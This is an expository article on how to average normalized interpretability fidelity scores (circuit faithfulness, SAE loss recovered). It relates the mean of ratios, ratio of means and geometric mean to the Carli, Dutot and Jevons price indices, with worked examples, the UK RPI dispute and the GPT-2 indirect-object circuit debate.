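# How to average normalized interpretability scores: mean of ratios, ratio of means or geometric mean, judged by price index theory

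## Normalized fidelity scores and three ways to average them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. An explanation usually comes with a stand-in for the network, either a small part of it that supposedly produces the behaviour being studied or a version of its internal state rewritten in terms people can read. Researchers replace the original with the stand-in and measure how much of the behaviour remains. They mostly express the result as a normalized fidelity score, which is 1 if the stand-in preserves all of the behaviour and 0 if it does no better than a network with the relevant parts disabled.

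Each input gives one score, but papers report a single figure for a whole set of inputs, and sometimes for several tasks or models at once, which requires some kind of average. This can be the ordinary mean of the scores, the total preserved behaviour divided by the total behaviour, or a geometric mean, and the three can give quite different results. Economists use the same formulas to build price indices, which combine the price changes of many goods into one number, and they have worked out in some detail how each formula behaves and where it fails.

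### Circuits and ablations

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position. The numbers these parts compute are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, for how well it would fit next.

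A circuit is a subgraph of this machinery that is hypothesized to carry out a particular task. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), defines it as a set of nodes and edges in the model's computation graph. The nodes are typically attention heads or whole MLPs, and an edge represents the flow of information between two of them. Nodes can also be smaller. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built circuits from single MLP neurons, and about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of a model's ability to make verbs agree with their subjects.

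The most studied task of this sort is indirect object identification. The model sees a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small, an old and widely studied language model, has 32,491 edges where the mechanism could lie. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports this count and looks for circuits that keep at least 85% of the model's performance with 1 to 2% of its edges.

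To test a proposed circuit, researchers ablate, or switch off, the rest of the model and check whether it still does the task. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes ablation as intervening on activations while the model runs to delete some causal pathway. The original activation has to be replaced with another value, and there are several options. Zero ablation uses zeros, which is simple but can push the model far outside its normal range of activations. Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a dataset, which removes whatever varies between inputs and keeps whatever is constant. Resample ablation, or activation patching, uses the activation from a run on another input, usually one that differs only in the detail that matters, such as "The key on the cabinet" for "The keys on the cabinet". The choice of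 ablation also determines what a score of 0 means, so it can change a circuit's score even when the circuit stays the same.

### From a raw score to faithfulness

The raw measurement in such a test is a number that tracks success at the task. For indirect objects it is normally the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Suppose the circuit on its own reaches a logit difference of 3. That figure is hard to interpret on its own, because the intact model might reach 3.2 or 9, and a model with every component ablated might reach 0 or 2.9. It also can't be compared directly with results on other tasks, where the metric may be a difference in probabilities, which can never exceed 1. Hanna and colleagues normalize because they wanted to compare results across the six tasks they tested, whose metrics have different ranges.

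The common remedy is to measure everything from the ablated baseline and to divide by what the intact model achieves:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *m* is the metric, *C* the run in which only the circuit is active, *M* the intact model, and ∅ the run with everything ablated (the empty circuit). *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses this ratio and interprets it as the proportion of the model's performance that the circuit explains. One of its circuits, with 86 nodes, handles agreement between subject and verb across a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like…"). It scores 0.21, so about a fifth of the behaviour remains when the rest of the model is ablated. Mueller and colleagues adopted the ratio for their benchmark because, unlike a plain difference between circuit and model, it gives 0 and 1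 a fixed meaning.

The same formula can be used with different metrics. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), a study of how models do sums, *m* is the logit of the correct answer divided by the largest logit. Miller and colleagues report that the original study of the indirect object circuit used an older version without an explicit baseline, dividing the circuit's logit difference directly by the full model's. This is the same fraction with m(∅) set to zero, which is a reasonable approximation for that task because a corrupted prompt that swaps in a third name leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely.

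### Sparse autoencoders and loss recovered

A circuit made of neurons or attention heads is often hard to interpret, because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a learned dictionary intended to address this. It represents an activation vector as a sum of a few feature directions, chosen from a dictionary that has many more directions than the vector has dimensions. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for SAEs, describes the standard design, in which an encoder maps the activation to a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and a decoder reconstructs the activation from that list. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but penalizes the use of many features, so the reconstruction leaves out some of the activation. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained, the omitted part accounted for between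 1 and 15% of the variance.

Does the loss matter to the model? One way to find out is to splice the reconstruction into the running model, in place of the true activation, and look at the cross-entropy loss. This is the standard penalty in language modelling, and it is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. The score is

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

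where the three losses come from the run with the activation set to zero, the run with the SAE's reconstruction, and the untouched model. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has the formula in this arrangement and evaluates it on 1,000 held-out sequences of 128 tokens.

Other papers write the formula differently, which can make one measure look like several. Karvonen and colleagues subtract in the opposite order in both the numerator and the denominator, which leaves the ratio unchanged. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) divides the extra loss that the SAE causes by the extra loss that zeroing causes, and subtracts the result from 1. With made-up losses of 3.0 for the intact model, 3.2 with the SAE and 8.0 with zeros, the displayed formula gives 4.8/5.0 = 0.96, and the Gated SAE version gives 1 − 0.2/5.0 = 0.96. The quantity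 subtracted from 1, here 0.04, is the unrecovered fraction.

SAE papers often also report a score computed from the activations and their reconstructions, without the model's output. The normalized reconstruction error, or fraction of variance unexplained, is the mean squared error of the reconstruction divided by the variance of the activations. One minus that fraction is the explained variance. For example, the value of 0.8046 in *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) means that the dictionary preserves 80.46% of the variance. Current papers report explained variance alongside loss recovered, as in the evaluation in *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026).

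### One form for all of them

All of these scores are the same kind of fraction, computed for a single item such as a prompt, a batch, a dataset, a layer or a model. The full gap, *g*, is the metric for the intact model minus the metric for the ablated baseline. The recovered gap, *h*, is the metric for the circuit or dictionary run minus the metric for that same baseline. The item's score is the fidelity ratio, *h* divided by *g*. If a lower value of the metric is better, as with a loss, both differences change sign and the ratio stays the same.

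| Score | Metric | Ablated baseline | Full gap *g* | Recovered gap *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit faithfulness | Logit difference or another task metric | All components ablated | m(M) − m(∅) | m(C) − m(∅) |
| Loss recovered | Next-token loss | Activation set to zero | L(zero) − L(intact) | L(zero) − L(SAE) |
| Explained variance | Squared error of the activation | Mean activation | Variance | Variance − squared error |

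Now let there be *n* items, with gaps $g_1, \dots, g_n$ and $h_1, \dots, h_n$. The mean of ratios divides first and averages afterwards:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{h_i}{g_i}$$

The ratio of means adds up the recovered gaps, adds up the full gaps, and divides once at the end:

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i}$$

The geometric mean multiplies the fidelity ratios together and takes the *n*th root:

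$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{h_i}{g_i}\right)^{1/n}$$

The ratio of means is a weighted mean of the fidelity ratios. Since each $h_i$ equals $g_i$ times the item's ratio, item *i* has the weight $g_i / \sum_j g_j$. A prompt on which ablation greatly reduces the model's performance therefore counts for more than one on which it has almost no effect. The mean of ratios weights every item equally.

Published papers average fidelity scores in different ways. Marks and colleagues average the metric over the dataset before they divide, Arora and colleagues define faithfulness as one expectation divided by another, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues work from average losses, so all of them compute a ratio of means. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' answers, computes the fraction for each instance and reports the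 median. Arora and colleagues also use a mean of ratios, because they compute a ratio of means within each of four agreement tasks and then plot the average over the tasks. Papers rarely spend more than a line on these choices, although Miller and colleagues found that the order of averaging and dividing substantially changes the score of the indirect object circuit.

### The same three formulas in price statistics

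To compile a consumer price index, a statistical office starts with groups of similar products, such as the brands of white bread sold in one region's supermarkets. It divides each product's new price by its old price to get the price relative, which is 1.10 for a loaf whose price has risen by 10% and 1 for a loaf whose price hasn't changed. The office then has to combine the group's price relatives into one figure. It usually has no record of how much people spent on each brand, so it has nothing to weight the price relatives by. A researcher averaging normalized scores over a few hundred prompts is in much the same position.

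Diewert (2020), in *Elementary Indexes*, traces the candidate formulas to three economists. In 1738 Dutot proposed dividing the average new price by the average old price. Carli took the arithmetic mean of the price relatives, the ratios of new to old prices, in 1764, and Jevons took their geometric mean in 1865. Replacing the old price with *g* and the new price with *h* gives the three averages of fidelity ratios.

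| Price statistics | Fidelity scores |
|---|---|
| Product | Item (prompt, batch, dataset, layer or model) |
| Old price | Full gap *g* |
| New price | Recovered gap *h* |
| Price relative, new price / old price | Fidelity ratio, *h*/*g* |
| Index of 1: no price change overall | Score of 1: full recovery overall |
| Carli formula | Mean of ratios |
| Dutot formula | Ratio of means |
| Jevons formula | Geometric mean |

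Interpretability researchers have argued over individual choices of average, but nobody appears to have applied price index theory to these scores as a whole. The results about prices are well established. We found the correspondence in the table by comparing formulas, and its implications for circuits and dictionaries are derived from it rather than taken from published findings. The correspondence also has limits. For example, a price is always positive, but a gap can be zero or negative.

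*Calculating Consumer Price Indices in Practice*, the International Monetary Fund's guidance for statistical offices, compares the formulas in a numerical example with seven varieties of a product. In one month, four varieties cost 10% more than at the start, and the three most expensive cost the same as before. With the starting level at 100, the Carli index is 105.7, the Jevons 105.6 and the Dutot 104.6. The Dutot index is the lowest because it implicitly weights each price change by the old price, and the prices of the expensive varieties did not change. The ratio of means weights prompts by $g_i$ in the same way.

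In that example the choice of formula shifts the index by about one point. Offices still take it seriously, because small errors at this level feed into everything built on top. According to Diewert, the Jevons formula is now the most common choice when only prices are available. Statistics Canada's *The Canadian Consumer Price Index Reference Paper* records that the agency made it the primary formula at this level in 1995, in place of the Dutot, and kept the Dutot for a few items such as tuition fees and car insurance premiums. Among its reasons is a convenience peculiar to the geometric mean: the average of the price relatives is also the relative of the average prices, provided that both averages are geometric. For gaps that are all positive the same identity reads

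$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{h_i}{g_i}\right)^{1/n} = \frac{\left(\prod_i h_i\right)^{1/n}}{\left(\prod_i g_i\right)^{1/n}}$$

so with a geometric mean it makes no difference whether one divides first or averages first. With arithmetic means it does.

### Three prompts, three scores

A difference of one point in a hundred would matter little to people who study circuits, but fidelity ratios can vary much more than the price changes of similar products. The following example uses one circuit and three prompts, with invented gaps measured in logit difference.

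| Prompt | Full gap *g* | Recovered gap *h* | Fidelity ratio *h*/*g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Sum | 6.1 | 5.5 | |

On prompts A and B, the circuit does most of what the model does, falling short by 0.4 each time. On prompt C, the full gap between the intact model and the fully ablated one is only 0.1, and the circuit alone beats the intact model, with a recovered gap three times the full gap. A fidelity ratio can exceed 1 when parts of the model outside the circuit suppress the right answer, because ablating them makes the answer stronger. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which tests small circuits on story prompts, attributes faithfulness values above 1 to neurons outside the circuit that are, on balance, suppressive.

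The mean of ratios is (0.9 + 0.8 + 3.0)/3 = 1.57. The ratio of means is 5.5/6.1 = 0.90. The geometric mean is (0.9 × 0.8 × 3.0)^(1/3) = 1.29.

The circuit recovers 157% of the model's behaviour by the mean of ratios, 90% by the ratio of means and 129% by the geometric mean. It therefore overshoots the model on the first and third formulas and falls short on the second. If the gaps were prices, a shopper who bought one of each product would pay 5.5, down from 6.1, but the Carli index (the mean of ratios) would rise by 57% and the Jevons index (the geometric mean) by 29%.

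Prompt C causes nearly all of the disagreement. Without it, the three averages are 0.85, 0.87 and 0.85, so the choice among them would hardly matter. With it, the mean of ratios gives a third of the weight to a prompt that holds less than 2% of the total full gap. The geometric mean dampens prompt C's ratio of 3.0 but still gives it a third of the weight. Statistics Canada prefers the geometric mean partly because extreme prices influence it less than they influence the Dutot formula. That advantage does not help here, because prompt C has an extreme ratio but tiny gaps, which barely affect a ratio of means.

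Whether a score of 1.57 is good depends on what the score is for. Mueller and colleagues distinguish between finding the components that help the model perform a task, where higher faithfulness is better, and finding a circuit that behaves as the model does, where faithfulness closer to 1 is better. By the first standard, the mean of ratios gives this circuit the best result of the three averages. By the second, it gives the worst, a distance of 0.57 from 1, compared with 0.29 for the geometric mean and 0.10 for the ratio of means. All three averages use the same six measurements, and the question is which one a paper should report as the circuit's faithfulness.

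## How far apart the three averages can be

In the example with three prompts, prompt C alone made the averages range from 0.90 to 1.57. Price statisticians have worked out what causes such differences between price indices, and their results also apply to fidelity scores as long as all the gaps are positive.

Let $r_i = h_i/g_i$ be the fidelity ratio of item *i*. A bar marks a mean over the *n* items, so $\bar r$ is the mean of ratios. *R* is the ratio of means, and *G* is the geometric mean. Variances and covariances divide by *n*, not *n* − 1.

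All three averages lie between the smallest and largest fidelity ratios. If every prompt scores between 0.8 and 0.9, the choice of formula can change the result by at most 0.1. The averages can therefore be far apart only if the ratios vary a lot, and even then they may be close.

### Ratio of means and mean of ratios

These two averages differ only in their weights. In the ratio of means, prompts A, B and C have weights of 0.656, 0.328 and 0.016 instead of a third each, and 0.656 × 0.9 + 0.328 × 0.8 + 0.016 × 3.0 = 0.90. To see what the change of weights does, write the ratio of means as $\sum_i g_i r_i / \sum_i g_i$, divide the top and bottom of the fraction by *n*, and subtract the mean of ratios:

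$$R-\bar r=\frac{\frac1n\sum_i g_i r_i-\bar g\,\bar r}{\bar g}=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(g,r)}{\bar g}$$

The numerator is, by definition, the covariance of the full gap and the fidelity ratio. Levell (2014), in *Is the Carli index flawed?*, states the same result for the Dutot and Carli indices and credits the proof to Carruthers, Sellwood and Ward. The result is an identity, so it holds for any data. In the example, the mean of $g_i r_i$ is the mean recovered gap, 1.833, and $\bar g\,\bar r$ is 2.033 × 1.567 = 3.186. The covariance is therefore −1.352. Dividing it by 2.033 gives −0.665, which equals the ratio of means minus the mean of ratios, 0.902 − 1.567.

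A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, so the difference also splits into three factors:

$$R-\bar r=\rho\cdot\sigma_r\cdot\frac{\sigma_g}{\bar g}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between full gaps and fidelity ratios, $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the ratios, and the last factor is the standard deviation of the full gaps divided by their mean. For the three prompts, the product is −0.837 × 1.014 × 0.783 = −0.665. If any factor is zero, the two averages agree. This happens, for example, when ablation reduces the model's performance by the same amount on every prompt, even if the circuit does well on some prompts and badly on others. Since a correlation lies between −1 and 1, the two averages can differ by at most the product of the other two factors, which is 0.79 here.

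### What the sign of the difference reveals

Because the mean full gap is positive, the mean of ratios exceeds the ratio of means only when the covariance between score and full gap is negative, meaning that items with small full gaps tend to score higher. If the mean of ratios is lower, items with large full gaps tend to score higher. Readers can check this in any paper that reports both averages, even without per-prompt scores.

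Leyland (2024) says in *Elementary Index Formulae* that the correlation is usually negative in price data, so the Carli index tends to exceed the Dutot. For example, a product on sale in the starting month has an unusually low starting price, so its price relative is high once the sale ends.

For circuits, one possible cause is that the recovered gap equals the full gap *g* plus the same constant *c* on every prompt. The fidelity ratio is then 1 + *c*/*g*, which is furthest from 1 where *g* is smallest. If *c* is negative, prompts with small gaps score lowest, and the ratio of means is higher than the mean of ratios. Prompts A and B fit this case exactly, with *c* = −0.4, a ratio of means of 0.867 and a mean of ratios of 0.850. If *c* is positive, as it might be when ablation removes components that suppress the right answer, prompts with small gaps score highest, and the mean of ratios is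 higher.

A single item can decide the result of the check. Prompt A has both a larger gap and a higher score than prompt B, so the covariance for those two is positive, but adding prompt C makes it negative. A scatter plot of fidelity ratios against full gaps would show whether the covariance reflects a general tendency or one unusual prompt.

### Geometric mean and mean of ratios

The geometric mean never exceeds the mean of ratios, and the two are equal only if all the ratios are equal. This is because the logarithm of the geometric mean is the average of the logarithms of the ratios, and since the logarithm curve bends downwards, that average can't be greater than the logarithm of the average ratio. The ratio of means can be above or below the mean of ratios, depending on the full gaps.

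The size of the shortfall depends on how much the ratios vary. Write each ratio as $r_i=\bar r(1+e_i)$, where $e_i$ is its relative deviation from the mean, so that the deviations add up to zero. For small deviations $\ln(1+e_i)$ is about $e_i - e_i^2/2$, and averaging over the items gives

$$\ln G \approx \ln \bar r-\tfrac12\operatorname{var}(e), \qquad\text{so}\qquad G\approx \bar r\left(1-\tfrac12\operatorname{var}(e)\right)$$

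Diewert derives this for the Jevons and Carli indices and traces it to Dalén (1992) and his own 1995 work. If the ratios have a standard deviation of 10% of their mean, the geometric mean is about 0.5% below the mean of ratios, and at 30% it is about 4.5% below. A reader who knows only the mean and standard deviation of a paper's fidelity ratios can use this to estimate their geometric mean.

For prompts A and B the approximation gives 0.849, which is correct to three decimals. With prompt C, the variance of the relative deviations is 0.419 and the approximation gives 1.24, compared with the true value of 1.29. This is closer than expected for such scattered ratios, because the next two terms in the series for the logarithm, +0.064 and −0.066, happen to cancel almost completely.

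The approximation can also fail badly. The series for $\ln(1+e_i)$ diverges if $e_i$ is greater than 1, that is, if a ratio is more than twice the mean. Prompt C, at 1.9 times the mean, is just inside this limit. If nine prompts have a fidelity ratio of 0.9 and a tenth has a ratio of 9, the mean of ratios is 1.71 and the geometric mean is 1.13, but the approximation gives −0.02, even though the geometric mean of positive numbers is always positive. Ratios near zero can make the approximation too high. If prompt C had a ratio of 0.01 instead of 3.0, the approximation would give 0.43 and the true geometric mean would be 0.19, because the logarithm falls without limit as a ratio approaches zero, while the squared deviation stays bounded.

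### Geometric mean and ratio of means

Since a geometric mean comes out the same whether one divides or averages first, the last approximation can serve twice, once for the *h*'s and once for the *g*'s. Each geometric mean is lower than the corresponding arithmetic mean by about half the relative variance. Dividing one by the other, and dropping everything beyond second order, gives

$$G\approx R\left(1+\tfrac12 v_g-\tfrac12 v_h\right)$$

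where $v_g$ is the variance of the full gaps divided by their squared mean, and $v_h$ is the same for the recovered gaps. Diewert credits this result to Carruthers, Sellwood and Ward as well. The two averages are therefore close if the recovered gaps are about as spread out, in relative terms, as the full gaps. He expects this to be the normal state of affairs for prices, because the relative spread of prices within a product group changes little from one period to the next.

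It is less clear whether this is normal for circuits. A circuit that recovers the same share of every gap leaves the relative spread unchanged, and all three averages agree. If a circuit instead falls short by the same amount on every prompt, the mean recovered gap drops but the absolute spread stays the same, so the relative spread rises and the geometric mean falls below the ratio of means. This happens on prompts A and B, where $v_g$ is 0.111 and $v_h$ is 0.148.

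With prompt C included, $v_g$ is 0.613 and $v_h$ is 0.548. The approximation correctly puts the geometric mean above the ratio of means, but it estimates the geometric mean at 0.93 when the true value is 1.29. The full gap on prompt C is only 5% of the average full gap, and the approximation greatly understates how far one such value pulls down a geometric mean. The three full gaps have an arithmetic mean of 2.03 and a geometric mean of 0.93, but the second-order formula puts their geometric mean at 1.41.

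| Quantity | A and B, from the relation | A and B, exact | A, B and C, from the relation | A, B and C, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R* − r̄, from the covariance | 0.017 | 0.017 | −0.665 | −0.665 |
| *G*, from the variance of the ratios | 0.849 | 0.849 | 1.24 | 1.29 |
| *G*, from the change in relative spread | 0.851 | 0.849 | 0.93 | 1.29 |

The ratio of means can be higher or lower than the other two averages. It is the highest of the three on prompts A and B, and the lowest when prompt C is included.

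Leyland has a simple way of showing which kind of odd item affects which formula. She takes ten products, nine of which cost 1 in both periods, and varies one price of the tenth between 0.1 and 10. Carried over to circuits, nine prompts have a full gap and a recovered gap of 1, and the extreme cases for the tenth are these:

| Tenth prompt | Mean of ratios | Geometric mean | Ratio of means |
|---|---|---|---|
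| *g* = 0.1, *h* = 1 | 1.90 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| *g* = 10, *h* = 1 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| *g* = 1, *h* = 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| *g* = 1, *h* = 10 | 1.90 | 1.26 | 1.90 |

A tiny full gap nearly doubles the mean of ratios but hardly changes the ratio of means. A huge full gap that the circuit mostly fails to recover distorts the ratio of means more than the other two averages. Leyland concludes that price statisticians should check for suspiciously high price relatives when they use the Carli formula (the mean of ratios), suspiciously low ones with the Jevons (the geometric mean), and high starting prices with the Dutot (the ratio of means). The same checks make sense for fidelity ratios and full gaps.

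### The formula effect in British inflation

Britain has two well-known consumer price indices, the Retail Prices Index (RPI) and the Consumer Prices Index (CPI), and for some years the difference between a mean of ratios and a geometric mean was a matter of public dispute there. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) compiles both indices from largely the same sample of prices but uses different formulas at the lowest level. Levell reports that the RPI used the Carli formula for 27% of its lowest-level groups and the Dutot for 29%, while the CPI used the Jevons for 63%, the Dutot for 5% and the Carli for none. The remaining groups used weighted formulas.

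The formula effect is the part of the difference between the two inflation rates that comes from these formulas. According to Levell's figures, it averaged 0.5 percentage points in 2005–2009 and 0.9 from 2010. Courtney (2016), in *Consumer Price indices in the UK*, gives an average of 0.6 points a year since the CPI began and also 0.9 for the later period. He considers the effect unusually large by international standards and attributes this to Britain's broad item definitions, which make price changes within an item vary more. The variance relation would also lead us to expect a larger effect when price changes vary more.

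The jump in 2010 came almost entirely from clothing, and Leyland describes how it happened. In 2008–09 Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, queried the clothing prices in the CPI, which were falling in a way that other countries' were not. Unsold clothes tend to leave the shops at a heavy discount, and when a replacement was too different to compare directly, ONS treated its full price as equivalent to the old item's final sale price. The index therefore missed the rise back to full price. To correct this, ONS told its price collectors to accept more replacements as comparable. It also told them to collect prices for all available products in January, the month with which the index compares the rest of the year, and to stop avoiding sale items when they chose new products that month. The share of sale prices in the January sample rose from around 12% to 18% in 2010 and 22% in 2011. ONS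 considered the changes minor and introduced them without testing.

Because more products were on sale in January, more had a low starting price and later a high price relative. Leyland illustrates the problem with four products, one of which rises from 1.0 to 6.0 while the others stay at or near their starting prices of 5.5, 6.0 and 4.5. For these prices, the Carli index is 2.3, the Jevons 1.59 and the Dutot 1.31. Like prompt C, the product that rises has a small denominator and therefore a large ratio.

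In 2012 the formula effect for clothing averaged 6 percentage points. A difference of that size between a Carli and a Jevons index roughly corresponds to price relatives with a standard deviation of about 35% of their mean, since half of 0.35² is about 0.06. The three fidelity ratios in the example have a relative standard deviation of 65%. The clothing episode also suggests that a circuit's score could change for reasons unrelated to the circuit. If a benchmark added prompts with small full gaps on which circuits tend to overshoot, the mean of ratios would rise and the ratio of means would barely change.

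### What became of the Retail Prices Index

The dispute was also about money, because the government had used the RPI to raise benefits and public pensions and switched to the lower CPI at about the time the formula effect grew. In a report on Britain's consumer price statistics, Diewert (2013) recommended dropping the Carli formula from the RPI, partly because the formula is biased upward when prices change and then change back. He suggested replacing it with either the Jevons formula or the geometric mean of the arithmetic and harmonic means of the price relatives. On the three prompts, the second option would give 1.32, close to the ordinary geometric mean.

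ONS held a public consultation on the RPI in late 2012, and most of the roughly 400 respondents wanted to leave the index unchanged. ONS kept it as it was, but in March 2013 it began to publish RPIJ, a version that replaces the Carli formula with the Jevons, and the RPI lost its status as a national statistic. Levell calculates that RPI inflation averaged 2.9% a year between 1998 and 2013, while RPIJ inflation would have averaged 2.5%. Over fifteen years, that compounds to a difference of about 6% in the price level.

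HM Treasury and UK Statistics Authority's *A Response to the Consultation on the Reform to Retail Prices Index* (2020) later set February 2030 as the date when the RPI will adopt the methods and data of CPIH, a version of the CPI that includes owner-occupiers' housing costs. The Chancellor would not consent to an earlier date because he wanted to protect holders of certain RPI-linked government bonds, the last of which matures in 2030. The government also ruled out compensation for bondholders. The Royal Statistical Society strongly disagreed with the plan and wanted to keep the RPI unchanged until 2030, then align it with the Household Costs Indices, which aim to measure inflation as households experience it.

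The Office for National Statistics (2026) now gives the date as "from 2030 (at the earliest)", and the RPI still lacks accreditation. *Inflation shows unexpected fall across all three measures* (Withers, 2026) reports that RPI inflation was 3.0% and CPI inflation 2.6% in June 2026. The gap of 0.4 percentage points also reflects differences in coverage and weights, so it doesn't measure the formula effect alone.

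The experts who advise on the indices are still discussing which formula to use. Leyland wrote her paper for two of their panels, as a draft with more questions than answers. She asks whether the Carli formula should be ruled out everywhere. It is plainly unsuitable for clothing when the sample includes January sale prices, but it can be an unbiased estimator under other conditions. She also asks whether the Household Costs Indices should use the Dutot formula more, at least for products with fairly similar prices, because the public can easily understand it, and whether using several formulas in one index might let their biases offset each other. According to minutes from the UK Statistics Authority, the panels broadly agreed that the paper was more balanced than some recent commentary, and Leyland agreed to revise it for likely publication by the Royal Statistical Society.

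## The dispute over averaging circuit scores per prompt or over the whole set

Interpretability researchers' disagreement about averages started with one circuit, the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to identify indirect objects. Its discoverers reported that it achieves 87% of the model's performance, calculated as a ratio of means. Two years later, other researchers calculated a mean of ratios for the same circuit and got a substantially higher result, with some prompts scoring tens of thousands of percent. In 2026, a third group argued that such extreme scores are mostly harmless but that the ratio of means is still the better choice.

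### How the circuit got its 87%

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found 26 attention heads that together account for most of the model's ability to pick the right name. In the sentence about Mary and John, some heads detect that one name (John) has occurred twice. Others use this signal to reduce later heads' attention to the repeated name, and the name mover heads then copy the remaining name (Mary) to the output. The circuit also contains negative name movers, which make the right answer less likely, and backup name movers, which do little until someone knocks out the regular ones.

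To test the circuit, the researchers filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, and replaced the output of every attention head outside the circuit with an average. They left the MLPs intact. They took the average over sentences with the same templates but three unrelated names, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to". These sentences have the same grammar but no repeated name. Averages over the original sentences would still have carried the information that one name occurs twice, which helps identify the answer.

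Over 100,000 prompts, the intact model had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The circuit's mean logit difference differed from the model's by 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so the circuit's score is 87%. No ablated baseline is subtracted, so *g* is the model's logit difference on each prompt and *h* is the circuit's.

Wang and colleagues considered this test insufficient because a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers does about as well, even though the full model uses those heads. They therefore added a second criterion, completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to remain similar when the same heads are removed from both. They did not report how the 87% varies from prompt to prompt.

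### Dividing before averaging

Miller and colleagues repeated the test in 2024 and varied its details. To compare the averages, they kept the original ablation, which replaces the outputs of whole heads with their means at specific token positions. They calculated the score both as a mean of per-prompt ratios and as a ratio of means over the whole set. They did this for sentences that introduce the indirect object first ("Mary and John … John gave") and second ("John and Mary … John gave"), and varied the number of sentences used to calculate the heads' mean outputs.

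Taking the ratio for each prompt and then averaging gave substantially higher scores than the original order. By the covariance relation, the circuit therefore scored higher on prompts where the model's own logit difference was small. The second sentence type also scored consistently higher than the first, and the score rose steadily as more sentences went into the averages.

Scores on individual prompts varied enormously. The charts omit a few that were in the tens of thousands of percent, but even the interquartile range was as wide as 50%. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual examples. They argued that a good circuit should have low variance across prompts, because otherwise its average may partly result from very high scores offsetting very low ones. They recommended testing circuits in both the average and worst cases.

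A single outlier of this size can noticeably change a mean of ratios. Suppose a test set has 1,000 prompts and the full model's mean logit difference is 3.56. If the model's logit difference on one prompt is 0.015 and the circuit's is 3, that prompt scores 200, or 20,000%. It adds 0.2 to the mean of ratios, which could raise the score from 87% to 107%, but less than 0.001 to the ratio of means. Logit differences this small are likely in a large sample, because the model prefers the wrong name on 0.7% of prompts and its logit differences must therefore range from positive through zero to negative.

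A reviewer of the original paper had already asked whether the order of averaging matters. The paper's authors replied that it does not, because the mean is linear, so averaging the logit differences gives the same number as subtracting the average logits. This is true of the subtraction, but the score also involves a division, where the order can matter.

The reply fails when the circuit's logit difference is 1 on all twenty prompts, while the model's is 1 on eleven and −1 on nine. The model's mean is 0.1, so the ratio of means is 10. The mean of ratios is only 0.1, because dividing 1 by 1 or by −1 gives back the model's logit difference. With a larger set of prompts, the model's positive values could outnumber its negative ones by so little that its mean is one billionth. The ratio of means would then be a billion and the mean of ratios one billionth.

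In this example the ratio of means becomes extreme, whereas with the real circuit the mean of ratios did. A ratio of means is unstable when positive and negative full gaps nearly cancel in the total. That isn't a danger for indirect objects in GPT-2 small, where almost all the gaps are positive. A mean of ratios is unstable when even one gap is close to zero, however large the others are. The reply fails even without negative gaps, because prompts A, B and C have only positive gaps and the two orders still give different results.

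### Extreme scores and small gaps

Single prompts might score so badly because a circuit chosen for its average performance suits some prompts better than others. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) tested this explanation in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* by giving every prompt its own circuit. They used two small language models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, on three tasks: subject–verb agreement, indirect objects, and "greater-than", in which the model has to complete a phrase like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year.

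The score, unfaithfulness, is the distance of the fidelity ratio from 1. A perfect circuit scores 0, and ratios of 0.8 and 1.2 both score 0.2. The baseline is the model's output on a corrupted prompt, such as one with a singular subject instead of a plural one.

The scores still varied greatly. With circuits of about 826 edges, most agreement prompts of the form "The [plural noun] from the [plural noun]" had low unfaithfulness, but one, sample 78, reached about 20. No other prompt can have caused this, because the algorithm built that circuit for sample 78 alone.

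The score of sample 78 also changes erratically with circuit size. With just 31 edges, its unfaithfulness is 0.267, which corresponds to a fidelity ratio of either 0.733 or 1.267. As the algorithm adds edges, the unfaithfulness rises to around 80. One would expect unfaithfulness to fall as the circuit includes more of the model, and it must reach 0 when the circuit includes every edge.

Wu and colleagues explain this by comparing the circuit and the model to two curves that can cross at a point. A small circuit may compute something quite different from the model and still agree with it on one input. A larger circuit may be closer to the model overall but further from it on that input. Scores for a whole set of prompts are steadier because coincidental agreement on one prompt affects them less. For single prompts, they therefore also use a pessimistic version of the score, the worst value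 over all the larger circuits they tried.

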